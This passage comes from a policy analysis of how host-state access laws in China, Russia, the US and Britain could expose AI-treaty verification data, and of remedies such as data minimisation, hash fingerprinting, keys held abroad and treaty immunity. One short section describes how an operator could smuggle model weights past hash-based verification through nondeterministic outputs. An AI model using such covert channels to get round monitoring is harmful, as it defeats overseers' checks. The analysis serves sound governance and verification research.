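**Custody.** A local company would hold all three kinds of record in either country, as in the original example. Giving the sensor server to a foreign verifier could weaken its protection in the United States. A part of FISA that has not lapsed lets the President, through the Attorney General, approve surveillance for up to a year without a court order. The surveillance must collect only technical signals from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls, and it must be unlikely to pick up Americans' communications. A server that a foreign inspectorate owned and used only to send readings to its own headquarters might well meet both conditions.

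An American company that held the encryption keys to the workload logs might have to surrender them. In 2013 a federal court ordered the small email provider Lavabit to hand over its encryption keys, and its owner shut the service down. Britain has a more direct power under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. The authorities can demand a key from anyone they reasonably believe has it, usually with a judge's permission, and refusing can mean up to five years in prison in a national security case. A foreign verifier could keep the keys abroad, but an inspector who carried one into Britain would need immunity from such demands.

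American officials would hardly need Section 702 to get the registry entry. They could use the ordinary criminal, civil and regulatory tools for obtaining company records described by the Department of Justice (2023). These include subpoenas, which often need no judge's approval in advance, though a company can contest one in court. The government can also require companies to report information. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to declare very large computing clusters and their locations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The hypothetical site would have had about a fifth of the computing power needed to trigger that duty. In Britain, a warrant for an intelligence agency to intercept the sensor feed or hack the company's server normally needs approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner.

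In both countries, the company could challenge an order but often could not tell the verifier about it. A Section 702 directive requires the company to help in a way that keeps the collection secret, and British law makes it a crime to reveal an interception warrant without authority.

Neither country has a general rule against sending power readings or chip counts abroad. The United States restricts exports of some technology and, since 2025, transfers of large sets of sensitive personal data to China and Russia. Britain limits transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. Secrecy laws could also apply if the site did military work. Even so, a verifier would be much less likely than in China to need official permission for an ordinary sensor feed.

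### Are the legal differences decisive?

| | China | Russia | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from outside the agency | No court role in the main intelligence and data laws | A court for interception, but none for copying databases | A court approves the yearly rules under Section 702, but not each target | A minister and a judicial commissioner for notices and most intelligence warrants |
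| Challenges by companies | No known case of a company contesting an intelligence request | Telegram sued and lost | Yahoo lost in 2008; a data centre company won in 2022 | Apple sued and defeated a request for total secrecy |
| Can the company warn the verifier? | Very risky | It may not know about the access | Usually not | Usually not |

The main argument for treating the differences as decisive is what judges have done. The American surveillance court ruled against the government in a secret national security case, and the appeals court agreed. The British tribunal rejected the Home Office's secrecy request during a dispute with one of the world's largest companies. Both governments must obey published statutes, and legislators can refuse to renew them, as Congress did in June 2026. Agencies may still break the rules, but officials have reason to expect that someone may find out. A company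 could also ask a court to enforce a law exempting treaty records from access orders. In China, a similar exemption would depend much more on the goodwill of the officials it was meant to restrain.

A foreign treaty partner could reply that these victories belonged to companies and did not last. Congress changed the definition of a provider two years after the data centre company won. British ministers reportedly replaced one notice with another. Collection continued after Section 702 expired. The public could debate the order to Apple only after someone leaked it.

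Foreigners are in an even weaker position. The purpose of Section 702 is to collect the communications of non-Americans outside the United States. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to it because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages, which secrecy makes almost impossible. The European Court of Human Rights did not require such proof in Zakharov v. Russia. A 2022 US executive order created a special court to review complaints from people in approved places. The Attorney General approved the European Union and Britain in 2023, but not China or Russia.

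Britain's rules also favour people at home. An agency that has intercepted communications in bulk needs an extra warrant before searching for the messages of someone known to be in the British Islands, but not for those of someone in Beijing. Foreigners have somewhat better prospects in court, because the European Convention on Human Rights still binds Britain. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that two people living abroad could rely on the Convention over communications that British agencies might have intercepted and searched in Britain.

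The first argument is stronger as a comparison of legal systems, and it gives an ally good reason to prefer an American or British host. The second is stronger for a rival such as China, which would need to know whether American agencies could read its inspectors' data without telling it. They lawfully could. The data centre company would be better placed to object, but it would have to spend money and risk its relations with its own government to protect a foreign inspectorate's secrets. Yahoo and Apple were defending their customers, whereas the company might see the inspectors only as a burden imposed by the treaty.

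## What AI verification proposals would change

The Chinese, Russian, American and British access laws were written without an AI treaty in mind, and a treaty could change how they apply to monitoring data. Published proposals give this possibility little attention because they mostly address how to keep an inspected country's secrets from foreign inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, considers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal and sovereignty problems. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the Oxford study by Harack and colleagues discuss where monitoring data would be kept and who could read it, but their safeguards do little to limit what a host state does with the data at home.

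### Storage and access in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, each government would send the treaty's technical body a register of its larger chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. The government would therefore have a complete copy before the technical body did. The draft has no rule binding the ministry that compiles the register, which would be needed to keep it from that government's security services.

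Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that companies could send hardware inventories privately to a central verifier, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps states' declarations of nuclear material confidential. This would bypass the ministry, but Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve because it needs an international body that can compel companies to report. An officer could still ask the company for a copy of the inventory.

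The draft protects training code and data more carefully. The technical body's staff would read them under supervision, with access logs and safeguards against copying. The body must also take precautions to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets". These duties bind the treaty's staff and inspectors, but not the host state's police or intelligence services. The draft also doesn't specify where the technical body would keep its records, and it doesn't give those records immunity from search.

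Under another clause, the technical body must pass all the information it receives or generates to the United States and China, and may not "filter or withhold" any of it. This is meant to support separate American and Chinese verification efforts, which would build on each country's intelligence services. So if the hypothetical data centre were in China, Chinese intelligence would be an intended recipient of its treaty records.

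This arrangement is fairly balanced between Washington and Beijing, since each would receive the other's data, but it is much worse for everyone else. If an Indian company rented chips at the site, both governments would receive its records, while India would have no matching right to their data. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the duty to protect commercial secrets, and the draft does not explain which rule would prevail.

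The draft's whistleblower protection has a related gap. It covers people who report violations of the treaty, such as false declarations. If an officer told an employee to leave chips off the register, the employee could report this and claim protection. But if the officer only read the workload logs, the employee would probably have no violation to report, because the draft does not forbid domestic access. Adding a ban on such access would also protect employees who reported a breach of it.

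### Storage and access in the Oxford study

Harack and colleagues call the inspected side "the Prover" and generally treat it as a single actor, the state. This makes sense for a study of what rival governments can learn about each other, but it hides any conflict between a data centre's customers and its host government.

In the study's main design, the data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that reveal nothing about a file but can later be used to prove that nobody has changed it. When the verifier wants to check a job, the operator sends the original files to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. Software there tests the files against the treaty's rules, reports the result to both sides, and deletes the files. If a human assessor has to look at something, they would pass on "one bit per judgment", in effect a yes or a no.

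The operator would keep its own hardware and data throughout. Harack and colleagues consider this an advantage because it avoids concentrating power in an international body. But it leaves the original files subject to the host state's laws.

The paper acknowledges that the host could seize a verification site by force, even if foreign guards protected it like an embassy. The host could also control which people and equipment entered, and monitor the signals coming out. The paper's main answer is to put the neutral centre in a third country and perhaps let either side wipe the centre's memory in an emergency. This answer does not include a legal ban on domestic use.

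A footnote comes closer to addressing the problem, suggesting that a domestic regulator could use the same technology to prove that it "lack[s] the ability to expose private personal or business data". Industry and civil-society groups would inspect the regulator's facility. This would guard against a regulator that wanted to look at private data, but the state would have to choose to adopt it, and an intelligence service could still go directly to the company for the data.

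The study takes no position on whether foreign verifiers should inspect sites themselves or rely on a domestic regulator's findings. The choice greatly affects the host state's access to monitoring data. If a Chinese ministry collected the evidence and certified the result, the state would receive the data first and the foreign verifier might never see them.

Few of the people working on these designs are likely to know Chinese access law well. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 specialists broadly agreed on a similar design. They thought mainland China had essentially no community working on AI treaty verification. The 2026 paper by Shih, Song and colleagues, which has Chinese co-authors, is an exception.

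### Does the host state already know?

A defender of these proposals could reply that the host government's access to monitoring data hardly matters, because the government already licenses and inspects the data centre, and its intelligence services can already demand the company's files. On this view, the host would learn almost nothing new from a treaty, while foreigners would learn a lot.

China already collects a good deal of information from AI companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration. Regulators can also require a provider to explain how its algorithm works and describe the source, type and quantity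 of its training data.

These rules concern services for the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to that public. Registration would not be required for a laboratory's failed experiments or for a model that a foreign tenant trained in China for customers elsewhere.

China is also building national platforms for computing power. In May 2025, the industry ministry published a plan to connect the country's public computing resources by 2028, using standard identifiers. By August, a national platform had linked up with platforms in ten provinces and other regions. The platforms are meant to match spare capacity with customers, so officials can use them to see where capacity is and how much is free. This matching doesn't require recording each job's code and data, and private clusters may stay outside the platforms.

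The objection is therefore strongest for the compute registry. Chinese officials could assemble most of a registry entry from licences, platform data and a few questions to the company. They could also get the site's total power use from the state-owned grid. Russia has its own register of data centres. The United States government knows less, because it no longer requires companies to report very large clusters. A treaty registry could give American officials more new information than it would give Chinese officials.

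The objection is weaker for workload logs and detailed sensor data. A security service can demand a record only if somebody keeps it, and the treaty would require companies to create records that many would otherwise delete or never make. The records would also differ from what officials now receive in several ways:

- **They would be continuous.** An officer could look back at what a site was doing before anyone suspected it. This would help in an investigation, though a company's billing records might already give much of the same history.

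- **They would follow a standard format.** Officials could compare rival laboratories without having to reconcile their different accounting systems. An industry ministry deciding whom to subsidise would probably value this more than a security service would.

- **They would be tamper-evident.** A company could not easily give the government a false version of its history. This matters if the company has exaggerated its capacity to win state support, or hidden a politically awkward customer.

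- **They would cover foreign tenants.** The logs would show what an overseas customer was running and when its activity changed. China's service registration would miss much of this if the customer's product was not available in China.

A security service would probably value information about foreign tenants most, because it cannot easily question them and may know nothing about their work. The verifier's requests would also be valuable, because if it suddenly asked for every record from one weekend, officers could infer what it suspected. Choosing most checks at random would make such requests much less revealing.

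The objection therefore holds for much of the registry but not for the most detailed records. It also depends on the state having already used its powers. A government with the power to question every data centre about every job would still need many officers and a reason to ask, whereas treaty records would arrive organized and searchable.

### Collecting less

The most reliable way to keep a record from a security service is not to create it. A treaty could require hourly power readings instead of readings every second, codes in place of customers' names, and deletion of records once the verifier has checked them.

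Collecting less data protects against every access power in the four countries, because if a file was never created, a Chinese officer cannot take it, Russia's FSB cannot copy it, and an American court cannot order a company to produce it. Coarser readings would probably also be easier to export from China.

Limiting what data a treaty collects does not affect a company's other records. The company needs customers' real names to send invoices, and Chinese law requires it to keep network logs for at least six months. A state could also order the company to collect data that the treaty leaves out, as Britain might with a technical capability notice.

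The verifier would quickly lose evidence as readings were averaged over longer periods. At full speed, a forbidden run at the hypothetical site would take about 14 hours, so hourly readings would give the verifier around 14 measurements of it. A daily average would mix the run with ten hours of other work, and the run would take up only 2% of the period covered by a monthly average.

Inspectors could fill some of the gaps, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now. But inspection is labour-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. An operator that knew the schedule could finish a forbidden run between visits. Surprise visits would be better, but the host would have to let inspectors in at short notice.

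Deleting records early has a similar drawback. If a whistleblower reported in June that a run had taken place in January, the verifier would have no records left to check. A treaty could require keeping a small random sample for longer, but the sample might miss the relevant jobs.

### Sending out only the result

Another possibility is to let the verifier learn whether the site has complied without seeing the underlying data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that could help to do this. It has not yet been built and tested as a whole. It would work as follows:

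1. All traffic between the AI cluster and the outside world passes through the device, which calculates a hash for each group of data packets. A hash is a short digital fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it, but changing the data would change the fingerprint.

2. The verifier receives the hashes and records when they arrived. The operator stores the original data.

3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, usually at random, and asks for the data behind them.

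4. The operator sends those data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the hashes and repeats the computations.

5. The verifier learns the result but does not see the data.

The number of checks can be small. According to Cankaya and colleagues, if one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site handles.

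This protects a company from foreign inspectors very well. It does much less to protect anyone from the host state, because the operator cannot know which hashes the verifier will pick and so must keep all the hashed data. In the basic design, the operator must store the full contents of all traffic entering and leaving the cluster for as long as the treaty requires. If the traffic is encrypted inside the data centre, the operator must store the keys as well.

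The archive could be very large. Cankaya and colleagues consider a hypothetical site with 20,000 chips that serves AI models to customers. They assume, as a worst case, that each chip produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Each token is sent in about 200 bytes of packaging, so the site would send out almost 700 terabytes a day before compression. Much of this would be repetitive packaging, but the archive would also contain customers' questions and the models' answers.

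An officer acting under China's Intelligence Law could ask for the archive, and the head of an FSB regional office could order a copy if the archive counted as a database. A treaty designed to show foreigners almost nothing could therefore leave the host state with a far more revealing record than power readings or a basic workload log.

Sending only the resulting hashes defeats some access powers. Russia's SORM equipment would collect little useful information from them, although it could still detect when the operator sent files for checking. Export rules should also be less of an obstacle, since a hash that reveals nothing could hardly endanger national security by itself.

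The files chosen for checking pose a harder legal problem. If the secure facility for checking them were abroad, the operator would have to export code and data that China might classify as important, even though no foreign official would read them. Building the facility in China would avoid the export, but Chinese officers could then gain access to the facility. A treaty would therefore need to approve such exports in advance.

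Secrecy creates other problems for the verifier. A result of "not compliant" would be a weak basis for sanctions if nobody could explain it, and human assessors who knew the explanation would be a security risk. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years. They add that assessors might have to live in isolation in extreme cases, but think this would usually be unworkable.

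An operator could get some data past the hashes because repeated AI computations do not always give exactly the same answer. They could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token this way. With every chip at its maximum rate, the hypothetical site could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in roughly 23 days. Cankaya and colleagues think making the computations exactly repeatable could largely close this gap.

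### Keeping the keys abroad

Apple's experience in China suggests that a treaty should specify where encryption keys are kept as well as where files are stored. A sensor could use public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts data and another decrypts it. The sensor would hold only the encryption key, and the verifier would keep the decryption key abroad. Officers who seized the sensor could not then use its key to read the measurements it had already sent.

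If the readings were encrypted with keys kept outside the host country, a state that copied the database could not read them. SORM, Russia's interception system, would collect only encrypted readings, and British officials could not make the local company surrender a key it had never had. Apple began storing Chinese users' iCloud keys in China in 2018, but the verifier would have no key hardware there for anyone to take over.

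Even if the encryption keys were kept abroad, the host state could still remove the server, block the feed, or demand the keys as a condition of continued access. Keeping the keys abroad would also hide little of a workload log from the state, since the company writes the log itself.

A host state also has a legitimate reason to object to a sealed box that sends messages the state cannot read, because the box might be reporting more than the treaty allows. The CAC summoned Nvidia over the mere possibility of location tracking, so it would be unlikely to ignore a foreign sensor sending encrypted messages from a major data centre.

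Cankaya and colleagues deal with this by splitting the light in the optical cable that leads to the verifier. The operator receives a copy of everything the device sends and can check that it contains only hashes. This works because the operator has the original data and can calculate the same hashes. The operator could not check encrypted sensor readings this way unless it could read or predict them.

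Cold War researchers faced the same conflict when working on seismic sensors to verify a nuclear test ban. Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States resolved it by authenticating the readings without encrypting them, so that the host could read every message but could not forge one.

More recent practice gives some hope for encryption. Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA as saying that it collects encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors around the world. An AI treaty could also use delayed disclosure, in which the data is encrypted with a new key each month and the verifier gives each key to the host a year later. The host could then check that the sensors had sent nothing improper, but it would learn only old readings. The verifier would have to accept that the host could eventually study everything the sensors had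 recorded.

### Immunity and limits on use

Technical measures do not give anyone a right to refuse an officer. A treaty could create that right by making the verifier's equipment and records inviolable, meaning that the host's officials may not search or seize them. It could also bar the host from using treaty records for anything except compliance, and protect employees who warn the verifier about an improper request.

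The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because all four countries have joined it. It makes inspectors' papers and approved equipment inviolable and allows inspectors to communicate with their headquarters in code. Inspectors carry that equipment with them, but an AI treaty would need similar protection for a server that stayed in someone else's building for years.

Immunity would remove the legal basis for an FSB order to the treaty's Moscow office or a British notice to the operator of a sensor network. A limit on use would be broader because it could also cover copies held by the company and the ministry. It might stop a prosecutor from using a workload log in a tax case, but it could do little about an intelligence analyst who remembered the log's contents.

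Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so the host could not use its own laws to excuse a breach. China, Russia and Britain are parties to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although it accepts much of the convention as customary law. A narrow exception applies to a state that agreed to a treaty in clear violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties.

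If the AI treaty made the verifier's server inviolable and a Chinese officer opened it under Article 16 of the Intelligence Law, China could not use that law to justify the breach. The other parties could demand that China stop, and could suspend the treaty if the breach was serious enough. But Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which rules out that defense, applies only when a state has broken a treaty obligation. Under the MIRI draft as written, an officer who only read the company's logs would probably not have broken one.

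Article 27 also applies between states, usually after a breach. It does not repeal the Intelligence Law, so an employee who refused to open the server room could still be detained under that law. Russia's 2022 law against enforcing European Court of Human Rights judgments shows how little Article 27 can achieve in practice, since the law covered many judgments that Russia was still bound to carry out.

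Immunity has failed in democracies too. In August 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into the video-conferencing system at the UN's New York headquarters. The agency could do this without sending an officer into the building or showing anyone an order.

Enforcement would be particularly hard under the MIRI draft. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Only the treaty's Executive Council could then formally find a violation. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, which must agree on such decisions, so either could block a finding against itself.

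The clauses would also limit the verifiers' freedom, because a host that could not search their equipment would want to approve it beforehand, restrict repairs and vet the staff. Immunity would have to be mutual, so the United States would have to accept servers in its own data centres that Chinese inspectors could use and the FBI could not search. Congress might find that harder to approve than the limits on AI training.

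### The hypothetical data centre with the remedies in place

Suppose the 20,000-chip data centre is in China and the treaty combines all four remedies. An international secretariat owns the sensors and their server, which are immune from search. The sensors report once an hour and encrypt their readings so that only a key held abroad can decrypt them. The workload log uses codes instead of customers' names. The company keeps the original traffic that was hashed for seven days, after which it may delete anything the verifier has not requested. A facility in a third country carries out the checks, and China has approved the necessary exports in advance.

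The table compares what a Chinese security officer could obtain from the site before and after these changes.

| Information | Without the remedies | With the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | All of it | Almost all of it, from the government's own copy and the company |
| Power use | Detailed readings from the sensor server | Total use, from the electricity supplier |
| Traffic with the outside world | Sensor readings | Similar information, from the internet provider |
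| Traffic between chips | Sensor readings | Only what the company measures for its own purposes |
| Customers and job times | The workload log, if the company has the key | Much the same information, from billing and scheduling software |
| Contents of customers' traffic | Whatever the company stores to support the checks | Up to seven days of stored traffic |

The remedies protect copies of the data held under the treaty much better than the company's own copies. In Russia, the FSB could order a copy of the billing database or search it through SORM. American investigators could subpoena the company's invoices, and a British agency could seek a warrant to hack its scheduling software. A treaty could forbid these uses of company records too, but few governments would agree to put their data centres beyond the reach of ordinary criminal investigations.

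The seven-day archive would be the most serious new exposure. At the maximum rate described earlier, it would hold almost five petabytes of outgoing traffic, compared with about 250 petabytes for a one-year archive. A shorter period would reduce the exposure further but give the verifier less time to react to a tip-off.

A foreign tenant could protect itself with confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips, including the H100, that hides a customer's data from the company running the machine. The company could then tell an officer how many chips the tenant had rented and when, but not what the tenant had computed on them. Harack and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to the hardware might be able to defeat this protection. In a Chinese data centre, the state could obtain that access under Article 16.

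The officer would have little reason to open the secretariat's server, since doing so would breach the treaty and might set off an alarm, and the readings would be encrypted. Asking the company for its customer accounts would be easier. The verifier would probably never hear about the request, and China would not have broken the treaty unless the limit on use also covered the company's ordinary business records.
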